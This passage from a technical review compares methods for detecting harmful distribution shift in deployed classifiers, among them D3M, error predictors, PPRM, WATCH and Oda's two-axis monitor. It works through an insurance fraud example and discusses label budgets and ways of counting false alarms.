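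2. For each of the m inputs in a batch, draw raw scores from the curves, convert them to probabilities with the softmax function, and pick a class at random according to those probabilities.
3. Compute the disagreement rate, the share of the m inputs for which the picked class differs from the network's prediction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a total of 5,000 draws and keep the highest rate:

   φ = max over k of (number of inputs where draw k differs from the prediction) / m

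5. Calculate φ for 1,000 batches resampled from held-out old inputs. The 90th percentile of these values is the threshold for a test at the 10% level.
6. After launch, calculate φ for each recent batch and raise an alarm if it reaches the threshold.

After launch, D3M needs no old data or further training. Its draws replace Detectron's rival models, but draws from the last layer alone mostly agree with the network's prediction. D3M therefore also picks the class at random in step 2 and has a temperature setting that can flatten the probabilities.

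Picking classes at random has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. If the network's probabilities are correct, a randomly picked class differs from the prediction exactly as often as the true label does. The average disagreement rate is then the network's own estimate of its error, and taking the highest of 5,000 rates raises it by a roughly constant amount. To this extent, D3M is another confidence monitor with the same blind spots. For the fraud classifier, the average rate is 15.9% before the change, 19.2% in Case A and 12.8% in Case B. With 500 claims, D3M would almost always raise an alarm in Case A. In Case B it would raise no alarm, whether the new claims were fraudulent or honest.

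### D3M's results

The paper tested D3M on the same three harmful shifts as Detectron. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm on batches of 50 shifted inputs. The KS test is the class-by-class version that Rabanser and colleagues used.

| Method | Level of the test | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS test | 5% | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 5% | 82% | 83% | 96% |
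| Detectron, entropy | 5% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| D3M | 10% | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The entropy version of Detectron averages the predictions of the classifier and its rivals, then runs a KS test on the entropy of the result. The D3M paper omits this version from its comparison. It also lists D3M's results at the 10% level next to the Detectron results that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at the 5% level, which favors D3M.

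D3M's rates are averages over ten training runs, with standard deviations of 33 percentage points on heart disease, 12 on CIFAR-10.1 and 2 on Camelyon17. On heart disease, D3M detected the shift more often with 10 patients (38%) than with 20 (25%), which makes sense only as noise. With batches of 200, it detected at least 99% of the shifts on all three datasets.

Even these averages are somewhat optimistic. The researchers searched for settings that gave few false alarms on old data and the most detections on the shifted data. Before launch, an operator can check for false alarms on old data but can't tune for detections, because the failure hasn't happened yet. The researchers also kept training new runs until they had ten with a false alarm rate below 10% on old data, and left out the rest. Discarding badly calibrated runs is good practice, and a hospital could do it too, but the resulting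 averages don't describe a typical first attempt.

The only harmless change in the paper comes from records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, with about 900 features per patient. The model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. The researchers trained it on admissions before 2018 and applied it to each half-year from 2018 on. The patient population changed somewhat, and the share who died varied between 3.0% and 4.5%, but the model's performance hardly dropped. D3M, checking 200 patients at a time, usually raised no alarm, and it was more reliable in this than the competing detectors.

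A monitor that never raises an alarm would also pass this test, so the researchers trained another model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added increasing numbers of patients over 85, whose death rate was 7.8%, compared with 0.8% for the younger group. The model's performance fell clearly, and D3M and all the other methods raised alarms. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that D3M can handle one kind of harmless change, a slow drift in the patients of the same hospitals. They don't cover sudden harmless changes, such as a new product or a hailstorm, where the old data are less informative about the new inputs.

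### What D3M's guarantee covers

The paper also proves that D3M seldom raises false alarms on harmless shifts, but only for an idealized version. That version searches all the models in a family that do well on the old data, while the real D3M draws models at random and relies on them doing well too.

The proof assumes that there are two classes and that the same rule, which belongs to the model family, determines the label of every input before and after the change. The classes therefore can't overlap, so the guarantee doesn't apply to an insurer if identical claims are sometimes honest and sometimes fraudulent. It also doesn't apply if the correct labels for some claims change.

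Under these assumptions, the false alarm rate of a test at level α is at most

α + (1 − α) · O(exp(−n · ε₀² + d))

Here n is the number of training examples, ε₀ is a small margin of error, and d is the family's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. For a simple family and a large training set, the last term is negligible. For a large neural network, d is usually far greater than n · ε₀², so the limit exceeds 100% and is useless. The paper identifies linear models and forests as the cases where the guarantee is practical.

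The larger gap is in the definition of "harmless". In the proof, as in Detectron, a shift is harmful if some well-performing model disagrees with the classifier more often on the new data than on the old. A lemma is meant to connect this definition to accuracy. Under the lemma, rising disagreement implies rising error if the old and new input distributions differ by at most κ in total variation and disagreement has risen by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the classifier's error on the old data. But if the distributions differ by at most κ, no event's probability, including that of disagreement, can rise by more than κ. Both conditions can therefore hold only in the trivial case where κ and ε are zero.

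The converse does hold. If the classifier's error has risen, then at least one well-performing model, the true rule, disagrees with it more often. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but the theory doesn't show that an alarm means lost accuracy. An operator who wants to ignore harmless changes needs that assurance. The paper also describes how D3M can miss harmful shifts. If the deployed classifier is poor to begin with, well-performing models may already disagree with it so much on old data that a harmful shift doesn't raise the maximum disagreement any further. D3M then raises an alarm hardly more often than it would by chance.

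### Predicting the classifier's mistakes

Disagreement is an indirect sign of mistakes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* estimates the mistakes themselves by training a second model, the error predictor, to predict from an input how wrong the main model will be. Predicting errors can be easier than the original task. In one of the paper's experiments, an image classifier does badly on blond men, so an error predictor only has to recognize pictures of them.

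The error predictor doesn't have to be accurate. The method uses it only to flag inputs that are probably wrong, with a threshold chosen on labelled old data. It then tracks the share of flagged inputs and reasons as follows:

share wrong now ≥ share flagged now − share flagged but right in the old data

Suppose the insurer's classifier got 10% of old claims wrong. The error predictor also flagged 10% of old claims, but the classifier had got only 7 points of these wrong and the other 3 right. If the predictor now flags 20% of claims, the classifier must be getting at least 17% wrong, and an insurer who tolerates a rise of 5 points should raise an alarm. A confidence sequence, which is a confidence interval that stays valid however often the insurer checks it, allows for sampling noise at every step.

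Treating a rise in flagged claims as a rise in errors assumes that the share of claims flagged but classified correctly hasn't grown. Suppose the classifier used to misclassify hail damage often, and a storm brings many more hail claims, but repair shops now attach photographs that make them easy to classify. The error predictor learned from the old mistakes, so it still flags these claims. The share flagged but classified correctly grows from 3% to 13% while the classifier's error stays at 10%, so the alarm is false.

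The paper checked the assumption on shifts where the true labels were available, and it held in about half of them. In the other half, the violation was often below one percentage point, which matters little if the tolerance is 5 points. But an operator without labels can't measure the violation, and in the hail example it would be much larger than in the tests.

These tests include many more harmless changes than D3M's. The researchers left parts of four datasets out of the training data and then gradually brought them back, which gave 7,273 shifts. They counted a shift as harmful if the same test would have raised an alarm using the true errors, which left about 4,300 harmless shifts. On average over the datasets, the method caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. This implies false alarms on very roughly 7% of the harmless shifts. Simply averaging the predicted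 errors caught 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false.

Natural shifts were harder to detect. For each US state, the researchers trained a model on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. Only 1.9% of the alarms were false, but the method missed 52% of the harmful shifts.

These results come from a more sensitive version of the test, which compares the estimated share of mistakes with the old share of flagged mistakes instead of all old mistakes. In the insurer's example, it would compare 17% with 7% rather than 10%. Comparing with all old mistakes lowered the share of false alarms on the census data from 1.9% to 0.4%, but it caught far fewer harmful shifts.

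The paper also compared its method with Detectron on 1,700 artificial shifts in a health survey, each at six batch sizes. With the largest batches, Detectron caught 98% of the harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. The error predictor caught 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false. Detectron also raised alarms in 1,126 of 1,700 batches of 100 inputs and 1,493 of 1,700 batches of 1,000, even though the shifts began only after the 1,300th input. A correctly calibrated test at the 5% level would have raised about 85 at each size. Detectron was probably miscalibrated in this set-up, so the 60% can't be attributed to the disagreement idea alone.

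### The classifier's confidence as a stand-in

The error predictor can be trained only if the classifier's mistakes are predictable. Its calibration accepts a threshold only if the classifier is right on fewer than 20% of the flagged inputs. No threshold can meet that limit with the insurer's overlapping classes, because the classifier is right half the time even at x = 0, where it is least certain.

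Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, drop both the error predictor and the 20% limit. They flag an input if the classifier's highest probability is too low, and choose the cut-off that best balances caught mistakes against needless flags on labelled old data. They also weaken the assumption to

flagged but right now ≤ flagged but right before + unflagged but wrong now

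The last term helps because unflagged mistakes also count towards the error. Flagged inputs that the model gets right can become more common, as long as unflagged mistakes increase enough to offset them.

In the overlapping-classes example, the best cut-off is close to 75%, so the flagged claims are those in the uncertain region. Of the old claims, 16.7% were flagged but right, so the estimated error is the current flagged share minus 16.7 points. The table leaves out sampling noise, which would make the monitor slower.

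| Situation | Flagged | Estimated minimum error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 26.5% | 9.8% | 15.9% |
| Case A: ambiguous new claims | 35.8% | 19.1% | 19.2% |
| Case A, but the classifier is right about every new claim | 35.8% | 19.1% | 12.7% |
| Case B: blatant fraud | 21.2% | 4.5% | 12.8% |
| Case B, but the new claims are honest | 21.2% | 4.5% | 32.7% |

In Case A, an insurer who tolerates a rise of 5 points sets the alarm at 20.9% and gets no alarm, while one who tolerates 2 points sets it at 17.9% and gets one. Both outcomes are correct. Margin density and D3M would treat both insurers the same, because neither method has a setting for tolerated loss. The monitor also correctly ignores the blatant fraud. The sensitive comparison from *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* would compare 19.1% with the old 9.8% and report a rise of 9.3 points, when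 the true rise is 3.3.

The assumption fails in the third row. The classifier has low confidence in its predictions for the new claims but happens to classify all of them correctly, so the insurer with a tolerance of 2 points gets a false alarm even though the error has fallen. In the last row, the assumption holds and there is no false alarm, but the monitor misses a failure that doubles the error.

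Schirmer and colleagues designed the monitor for test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps adjusting itself to new unlabelled inputs. They tested it with several adaptation methods on four streams of images. The error rose past the tolerance of 5 points on two of them, heavily corrupted photographs and school portraits from later years. The monitor raised alarms on both, within 25 steps for the corrupted photographs. It correctly raised none on unchanged photographs or on satellite images from later years, where the error climbed steadily but stayed within the tolerance. The satellite stream is the most relevant, because the images really had changed but an operator would have had no use for an alarm. The study allowed a 20% probability of a false alarm per stream, so the absence of alarms on two streams is weak evidence about the false alarm rate.

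The researchers checked their assumption against the true labels and found that it held for nearly all adapted models, apart from small violations early in some streams. The exception was the ordinary model that doesn't adapt, which violated the assumption throughout on the heavily corrupted photographs. The researchers attribute this to its fixed cut-off. The violation did no harm, since the error really had risen. But most deployed classifiers are of this ordinary kind, and the assumption is less secure for them than the overall results suggest. The study also found that the assumption of *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* failed in nearly every practical setting, although that method wasn't built for models that adapt.

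Confidence also failed to separate right predictions from wrong ones for methods that adapt only the last layer of a network, because they rescale that layer at every step, which makes the confidence values too similar. Schirmer and colleagues got a usable signal by instead measuring the distance from each input to the nearest class's typical representation. An operator would need labelled data to notice that confidence had stopped working.

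Both error-estimating methods test the average error since launch, not the current error. This keeps short disturbances from causing alarms, but also makes the monitors slower to detect a rise in error the longer they run. If a classifier has an error of 10% for 100 days and then 20%, the average takes another 100 days to reach 15%.

### A student that imitates the classifier

*STUDD* (2021) proposes training a second model, the student, to imitate the deployed classifier, its teacher, and monitoring how often the two models' predictions differ. Detectors that normally track a classifier's mistakes can track these disagreements instead, which requires no true labels. The paper compared the method with several others on 19 benchmark streams and found it useful for capturing drift.

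It assumes that the student stops imitating the teacher well at about the time the teacher starts to fail. Suppose the insurer's student puts its boundary at x = 0.1 instead of 0, so that the two disagree on 2.4% of old claims, or 12 in a batch of 500. In Case A, the number of disagreements rises to about 18, which a 5% test would detect about half the time. In Case B, it falls to about 10, whether the new claims are fraudulent or honest. The student should therefore raise fewer alarms about harmless changes than margin density does, but react later or not at all to harmful ones.

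The assumption can also fail in a way that causes false alarms. If the teacher is a large network and the student is a small decision tree, the student may have learned only the most common part of the teacher's rule. When a new product brings claims from a rare part, the student makes mistakes on them but the teacher doesn't, so the alarm reflects a weakness in the student.

### Ignoring virtual drift altogether

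The Real-Drift Detector reportedly reacts only to real drift, without labels. No detector can do this on every stream, because in situations like Case B the unlabelled data are the same whether the drift is virtual or real.

A detector without labels can filter out harmless changes only if real drift leaves a trace in the data that virtual drift doesn't. For example, a fraud ring might submit near-identical claims. But an honest car dealer may also send many similar claims after a hailstorm, and a change in the insurer's definition of fraud leaves no trace in the data.

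## How few labels are enough to confirm or dismiss an alarm?

After an alarm, an insurer can ask its investigators to settle a random sample of recent claims right away and count the classifier's mistakes. For a one-sided test, the number of claims they need is about

n = [ (z_α · √(p₀ · (1 − p₀)) + z_β · √(p₁ · (1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

where p₀ is the classifier's normal error and p₁ is its error now. The constant z_α is 1.645 for a significance level of 5%, and z_β is 0.84 for a power of 80%.

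The fraud classifier with overlapping classes normally gets 15.9% of claims wrong. In Case A, ambiguous new claims raise the error to 19.2%, and the investigators need about 790 labels to detect the rise. Detecting a rise to 25% takes about 110 labels. If the new claims in Case B are honest, the error reaches 32.7%, and about 35 labels are enough. The number of claims makes almost no difference, so an insurer needs about 110 labels to detect the rise to 25% whether it receives ten thousand or a million claims a month.

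An insurer that tolerates some loss replaces p₀ with 15.9% plus the tolerated loss, which raises the number of labels.

| True error now | Labels needed, no tolerated loss | Tolerated loss of 2 points | Tolerated loss of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.2% | 790 | 5,200 | harmless change |
| 25% | 110 | 190 | 620 |
| 32.7% | 35 | 50 | 80 |

Confirming a large failure takes few labels, whatever the tolerance. Confirming an error rate just beyond the tolerance takes many, but a wrong decision in that case also does the least harm.

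The labelled test can also raise false alarms by chance. If a label-free detector raises nine alarms a year about harmless changes and the insurer checks each one at the 5% level, the probability of wrongly confirming at least one is up to 37%. Testing at the 0.5% level brings this below 5%, but detecting a rise to 25% then takes about 200 labels rather than 110.

The investigators should also draw their sample from claims that arrive after the alarm. A batch that triggers a chance alarm contains more ambiguous claims than usual, so its error is higher too. For the margin density test with 500 claims, the expected error of a batch at the upper threshold is about 17.0% instead of 15.9%, although nothing has changed.

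### Choosing which inputs to label

Random sampling needs many more labels when mistakes are rare. Detecting a doubling of the error rate takes about 70 labels if it rises from 10% to 20%, but about 1,600 if it rises from 0.5% to 1%. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) addresses this by labelling more of the inputs the model is likely to get wrong, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The method needs only one batch of labels and works even if the model's scores are uncalibrated.

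Suppose a classifier gets 0.5% of claims wrong, and the 10% of claims with middling scores contain 80% of the mistakes. If the investigators take half their sample from this group and half from the rest, they need about half as many labels as with a random sample to estimate the error rate equally precisely. The estimate is still correct on average after a change. But if the change brings confident mistakes, as honest claims in Case B would, the investigators see fewer of them than in a random sample, and the part of the estimate that covers them has about 1.8 times the variance.

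Drift can also affect only a small part of the input space. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) divides a fixed number of labels per step between following up on what earlier labels showed and exploring the rest of the input space. It then charts the mean and variance of the largest errors in each labelled batch. This works well for finding a small region where the model has started to fail. But the largest errors are a poor guide to the average error, so an alarm doesn't mean that the model has exceeded its tolerated loss.

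### Asking for labels only after an alarm

MD3 already requests labels after an alarm and retrains only if accuracy has fallen. In 2018, Yu and colleagues built a similar two-layer procedure with a statistical test in each layer. Their main version, HHT-CU (hierarchical hypothesis testing with classification uncertainty), starts from an uncertainty value for each input:

u = distance between the classifier's probabilities and its predicted class

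The predicted class counts as probability 1 and every other class as 0. With two classes, a claim with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 has u = 0.04, and a claim with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has the maximum u, 0.71.

The first layer compares the average of u up to a cut-off point with its average over the whole stream. With K classes, n inputs before the cut-off and m after it, the layer raises an alarm when the overall average is higher by at least

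ε = √((K − 1) / K) · √( m / (2n(n + m)) · ln(1/α) )

This threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray by chance and assumes only that the values are independent and lie in a known range. Because it assumes so little, the threshold is high. In Case A, the average of u rises from 0.224 to 0.271. With 2,000 earlier claims and α = 0.01, the alarm comes after about 700 new claims. With fewer than about 520 earlier claims, the alarm would typically never come. The limit α also applies to a single cut-off and a single check, but the algorithm chooses its cut-off from the data and checks after every input.

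After an alarm, the second layer requests 2N labels, for the N inputs before the alarm and the N from the alarm onwards, where N is the size of the original training set. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the older half and measure its error on the newer half.
2. Train another on the newer half and measure its error on the older half.
3. Shuffle all 2N inputs, split them in two, and repeat the training and testing many times.
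4. Confirm the drift if either error from the unshuffled data is unusually far from the errors after shuffling.

If the test confirms the drift, HHT-CU retrains the classifier on the newer half. Otherwise it discards the alarm and restarts the first layer.

With N = 2,000, this test needs 4,000 labels per alarm, many more than counting mistakes does. It can also confirm a drift that retraining cannot fix. In Case A, the older half already contains about 700 claims from after the change, so a good classifier gets about 17.0% of the older half wrong and 19.2% of the newer half. At the 1% level, the test would confirm a drift nearly 30% of the time, even though the old decision rule is still the best one.

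### What Yu and colleagues found

Yu and colleagues tested HHT-CU on three real datasets, including USENET1, a stream of newsgroup messages. Precision is the share of alarms that came soon after a real change, and recall is the share of changes the detector found.

| Detector on USENET1 | Precision | Recall | Classifier's accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHT-CU | 1.00 | 1.00 | 85% | 31% |
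| MD3 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 76% | 72% |
| CDBD | 0.10 | 0.75 | 82% | 91% |
| HDDM, which tracks mistakes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 100% |
| No detector, no retraining | – | 0 | 57% | 0% |

HHT-CU did much better than MD3 and CDBD, the batch-divergence detector, but the comparison covers very few changes. The recall values are all multiples of a quarter, which suggests that the stream contained four changes. If so, HHT-CU raised four alarms, all correct, while MD3 found one change and raised about six false alarms. Yu and colleagues also class MD3 as unsupervised and do not say whether their version kept the labelled check that MD3 uses to discard false alarms.

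On Keystroke, the second dataset, HHT-CU again had a precision of 1.00 but found only about one change in seven. On Posture, the third, both HHT-CU and a plain KS test on each feature found every change without a false alarm. The KS test did so after 406 inputs on average, compared with 2,422 for HHT-CU, and used fewer labels.

A second version, HHT-AG, shows that a labelled check can use more labels than it saves. Its first layer is the same KS test on each feature, and its second layer tests whether the joint distribution of each feature and the label has changed. On one artificial dataset, HHT-AG used labels for 97% of the stream, while the KS test without a check used 78%, all of them for retraining. On USENET1, neither detector raised an alarm, and accuracy stayed at 57%.

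Since labels arrive only after a first alarm, the second layer can discard false alarms but can't recover changes the first layer missed. Yu and colleagues state this limit. On the 4CR data, where the labels change while P(X) stays the same, HHT-CU never requested a label, while DDM, a standard detector that tracks prediction errors, found the changes.

HHT-CU can also miss real change because its first layer reacts only to rising uncertainty. If the new claims in Case B are honest, uncertainty falls while the error doubles, so the insurer never requests the 35 labels that would reveal the failure. MD3 reacts to falls as well. In an artificial example from Sethi and Kantardzic, a change raised an SVM's error by 41 percentage points and lowered its margin density by 0.72.

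An operator can cover both gaps by continuously labelling a small random sample, even when there is no alarm. At ten claims a day, the insurer would have enough labels after about 11 days to detect a rise to 25%. This takes 3,650 labels a year, compared with about 1,100 for checking ten alarms with 110 labels each, but it also catches changes that don't affect the scores.

### Monitoring the error against a tolerated loss

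A steady supply of labels makes it tempting to check the error every day, which would multiply false alarms if each check were an ordinary test. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this with an anytime-valid test built from two confidence bounds:

1. Before launch, measure the model's error on labelled data and compute an upper bound U on its true error.
2. After each new label, compute a lower bound L on the average error since launch, using a bound that holds at all times at once.
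3. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε, where ε is the tolerated loss.

If U fails with probability at most δ_S and L ever fails with probability at most δ_T, then the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. The proof allows any kind of drift, including drift that continues over time, but it requires independent samples and a bounded loss, such as 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a mistake.

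The bound on the old error makes the test cautious. In one simulation, 1,000 labelled examples from before launch left a margin of about 2.5 points between the measured error and U. With a similar margin, an insurer with an old error of 15.9% and a tolerance of 5 points would get an alarm only once the new labels indicated an error above about 23.4%. An error of 22% would exceed the tolerated loss but might never trigger an alarm, however many new labels the insurer collected. Ten times as many labels before launch would cut the margin to about 0.8 points.

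Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the monitor on obvious visual changes that may not harm a classifier's performance. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits, set a tolerance of 10 points and gave it digits that were blurred, shifted sideways or crossed by a zigzag line. Only the shifted digits were consistently harmful, although they look the least damaged. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs and monitored how often a model's set of candidate labels included the right one. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

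How long the monitor takes depends on how far the error exceeds the limit. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, a larger rise in the loss shortens the expected delay.

### Adding predictions for unlabelled inputs

The insurer has many more unlabelled claims than labelled ones, and a second model could guess which of them the classifier got wrong. The guesses may be biased, but the few labelled claims can measure the bias. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses this idea in a method called PPRM. At each step, it estimates the error as

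estimate = A + η · (B − C)

- A is the share of labelled claims that the classifier got wrong.
- B is the share of unlabelled claims that the second model counts as wrong.
- C is the share of the labelled claims that the second model counts as wrong.

Suppose investigators settle 50 claims and find 9 mistakes (18%). The second model counts 7 of the same 50 as wrong (14%), and 12% of 750 unlabelled claims. With η = 1, the estimate is 18 + 12 − 14 = 16%. It is lower than 18% because the labelled claims were harder than average. If the second model is too harsh or too lenient, both of its rates are off by the same amount on average, so the bias cancels.

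The setting η controls how much the estimate relies on the second model. At its best value, the variance compared with using the labels alone is

1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)

where n and N are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled inputs, and ρ is the correlation between the second model's verdicts and the true mistakes. With 15 unlabelled claims for each labelled one, a correlation of 0.7 cuts the variance by 46%, but a correlation of 0.3 cuts it by only 8%. PPRM estimates η from the previous 60 steps, which keeps the estimate unbiased because η never depends on the current data.

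The estimates then go into the same kind of test as before, with the same limit on false alarms. Unlike the label-free error estimators, PPRM makes no assumption about how good the second model is, but it requires the labelled inputs to be a random sample of the current ones. If investigators check only the claims the classifier flagged, the correction is wrong for all the others.

In the main experiment, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, with 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. A larger network guessed the labels. The classifier's average error since the start crossed the tolerated limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. The label-free monitor by Schirmer and colleagues never raised an alarm during the test.

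The unlabelled images shortened the delay from about 200 steps to 160 and saved about 40 labels out of 800. The gain is modest partly because a PPRM estimate can range from −η to 1 + η instead of 0 to 1, and a wider range loosens the bound. The researchers derive the condition under which the lower variance outweighs the wider range. The test also allowed a total false alarm probability of 25%, so an operator who wants 5% would wait longer with either method.

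A better second model leads to an earlier alarm. In another experiment, the monitored system, a small language model, answered multiple-choice and similar questions, and harder questions began to arrive at step 200. The average error crossed the limit at step 280. The monitor that used only labels raised an alarm at about step 530, while PPRM raised one at step 509 with a weak second model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. When the second model was inaccurate, the version with an adjustable η did about as well as labels alone, but a fixed η = 1 could do worse. On unchanged questions, false alarms stayed below the target throughout.

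An insurer without a second model can use the classifier's own confidence instead. In the image experiment, doing this with a squared loss rather than a count of mistakes moved the alarm up from step 790 to about step 760.

PPRM can also run when labels arrive only every k-th step. It then uses a label-free lower bound for the steps in between, so the result depends on the assumption that PPRM otherwise avoids.

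### Naming the type of change

Even after confirming that error has risen, the insurer doesn't know whether retraining will help. *WATCH* looks for the cause with two conformal test martingales, the betting tests that rank each new value among earlier ones. The first uses only the inputs, while the second uses how wrong the model is on each input, which requires the true label.

When the input test detects a change, the error test starts weighting the old data to match the new mix. Suppose hail claims go from 5% to 20% of all claims. Old hail claims then get a weight of 4 and other old claims a weight of 0.84. If the classifier makes large errors on 30% of hail claims and 10% of the rest, the share of large errors rises from 11% to 14%. The weighted old data also give 14%, so the error test detects no change.

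| Input test | Error test | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild change in P(X), no action needed |
| Alarm | Alarm | Change in P(X) too extreme for the weights to correct |
| No alarm | Alarm | Change in P(Y\|X) |

Using data from a survey of medical spending, researchers changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 observations. The change was harmless, because the model's prediction ranges still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended. Over 200 runs, an ordinary conformal test still raised alarms on average, but the weighted one did not. On photographs with added brightness, the weighted test raised an alarm only for the most severe of three mixtures.

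When P(Y|X) changed, *WATCH* needed 116, 190 and 173 labelled observations on three datasets to detect it, while the sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537, 603 and 803. Both tests limited the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. However, they are not equivalent, because *WATCH* reacts to any unexplained change in the errors, including an improvement, and has no setting for tolerated loss. When both methods controlled the average run length instead, the gap was much smaller, and on one dataset both needed about 155 labels.

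The diagnosis also has weaknesses. In Case A, the change in P(X) fully explains the higher error, so an insurer with a tolerance of 2 points would get no alarm. If P(X) and P(Y|X) change together, both tests raise alarms and the table attributes the change to P(X) alone. The false alarm guarantee also applies to an idealized version of the method. Once weighting starts, the software relies on a frozen reference sample, which makes the p-values dependent, as described earlier. The guarantee then requires the estimated weights to be correct and the sample to match the old distribution exactly, as an infinitely large one would.

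### Oda's two-axis monitor

Oda measures the two kinds of drift on separate scales. Let Z record whether a claim comes from the reference window or the recent one. The information that a claim and its label carry about Z then splits into two parts:

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The first part measures how well the claim's details predict its window, and the second measures how much the label improves that prediction. If P(Y|X) stays the same, the second part is zero, however far P(X) has moved. Oda estimates both by training one classifier to guess the window from X and another to guess it from X and Y.

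In the hail example, the change from 5% to 20% gives a first part of 0.027, out of a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the share of fraud among hail claims also rises from 10% to 40%, the second part is only 0.005, because few claims are affected. Even an insurer that knew to look at hail claims would need roughly 400 labels in each window to detect the rise in fraud reliably.

The monitor reports real drift when the second part is large enough, and virtual drift when only the first part is large enough. When the first part exceeds 90% of its maximum, the windows barely overlap, and the monitor reports that they can't be compared. Without this third result, a small second part would look like evidence that P(Y|X) is unchanged.

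Oda tested the monitor on four families of artificial streams: two with real drift, one with virtual drift and one with no change. Each family had ten runs of 20,000 inputs. Across all 40 runs, the monitor raised no false alarms, missed no drift and always named the right type, taking 500 to 1,650 inputs to do so. With so few runs, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 9%.

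The study also compared the monitor with Oda's own re-implementation of *WATCH*, so the results may not hold for the original software. The re-implementation detected one family of real drifts much faster than the monitor, with delays of 34 to 51 inputs. On the other family it missed three of five drifts, and it raised alarms on two of five unchanged streams at every threshold tried, up to 10,000. A threshold of 10,000 guarantees only that false alarms come at least 10,000 inputs apart on average, so some false alarms in streams of 20,000 inputs are consistent with the theory.

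A second experiment tested whether the diagnosis helps decide when to retrain. Retraining after the virtual drift used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. The two-axis monitor classified the drift as virtual and kept the model, which saved those labels. After real drift it flagged the model for retraining, which raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% on one family of streams. But the 2,000 labels cover only retraining. The monitor also needs labels for the inputs it compares, and an operator who has to pay for those could easily need more than 2,000.

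Borderline drifts remain hard to judge. Repeated testing gave a confident verdict on them in 63% of runs, and those verdicts were split almost evenly between the two possible actions. A betting version of the monitor mostly gave no verdict on these drifts, but it took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long to decide clear cases.

### When labels arrive late

The method by Podkopaev and Ramdas accepts labels in delayed batches without losing its guarantee, but it can't raise an alarm before the labels arrive. In Oda's tests, the two-axis monitor detected a real drift after 1,300 inputs with immediate labels, 2,300 with labels delayed by 1,000 inputs, and 3,300 with labels delayed by 2,000. The monitor detected virtual drift as quickly as before, because that part of it needs no labels, and it still raised no false alarms.

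Label-free monitors can't always fill the gap when labels arrive late. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, the model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no label-free monitor gave a reliable signal. A detector that used month-old labels also stayed silent, but that is weaker evidence because the simulation covered only about 33 days.

An insurer whose investigations take three months can avoid most of this delay by moving a random sample of claims to the front of the queue. This works only if quick investigations reach the same verdicts as three-month ones. If they miss some of the fraud, the measured error will change even though the classifier and the claims have not, and the labelled check will also raise a false alarm.

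## Which label-free detectors raise the fewest false alarms in tests?

Several benchmarks have compared drift detectors, and their rankings differ. The benchmarks use different thresholds and ways of counting false alarms, and they often test on data where nobody knows when the real changes happened.

### Ways to count a false alarm

One way to measure false alarms is to cut the unchanged part of a stream into windows and calculate the share of windows that set off an alarm. Another is to calculate the share of unchanged streams with at least one alarm, which is what an anytime-valid test limits. This share grows with stream length, so 5% on streams of 1,000 inputs is worse than 5% on streams of 100,000.

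Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on which alarms the researchers count as correct. Cerqueira and colleagues count any alarm between the start of a change and a fixed number of inputs after its end. If that allowed delay is 1,000 claims, an alarm 1,200 claims after a sudden change is false, but it would be correct with an allowed delay of 1,500. Every alarm in the accepted period counts as correct, so repeated alarms there raise a detector's precision.

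The mean time between false alarms is the average gap between consecutive false alarms, whereas the average run length is the average time until the first one. The mean time between false alarms can't be calculated if a detector raises fewer than two false alarms.

Suppose an insurer tests two detectors on ten streams of 10,000 claims. Each stream changes after claim 8,000, and both detectors raise one correct alarm in every stream. Detector A also raises 20 false alarms, 100 claims apart, in a single stream. Detector B raises one false alarm in each of five streams.

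| Measure | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams with a false alarm | 10% | 50% | A |
| Unchanged windows of 500 claims with an alarm | 2.5% | 3.1% | A |
| False alarms per 10,000 claims | 2.0 | 0.5 | B |
| Precision | 33% | 67% | B |
| Mean time between false alarms | 100 claims | undefined | – |

The insurer's staff will have less work with A if they treat a burst of alarms as one incident, and less with B if every alarm starts a retraining.

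### Judging a detector by the retrained model

Many studies don't count false alarms. They retrain a classifier at every alarm and rank the detectors by the classifier's accuracy. This favors detectors that raise frequent alarms, because frequent retraining on recent data helps a classifier keep up with a changing stream, even when the alarms are false. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier demonstration by Albert Bifet that retraining at fixed intervals can beat sophisticated detectors.

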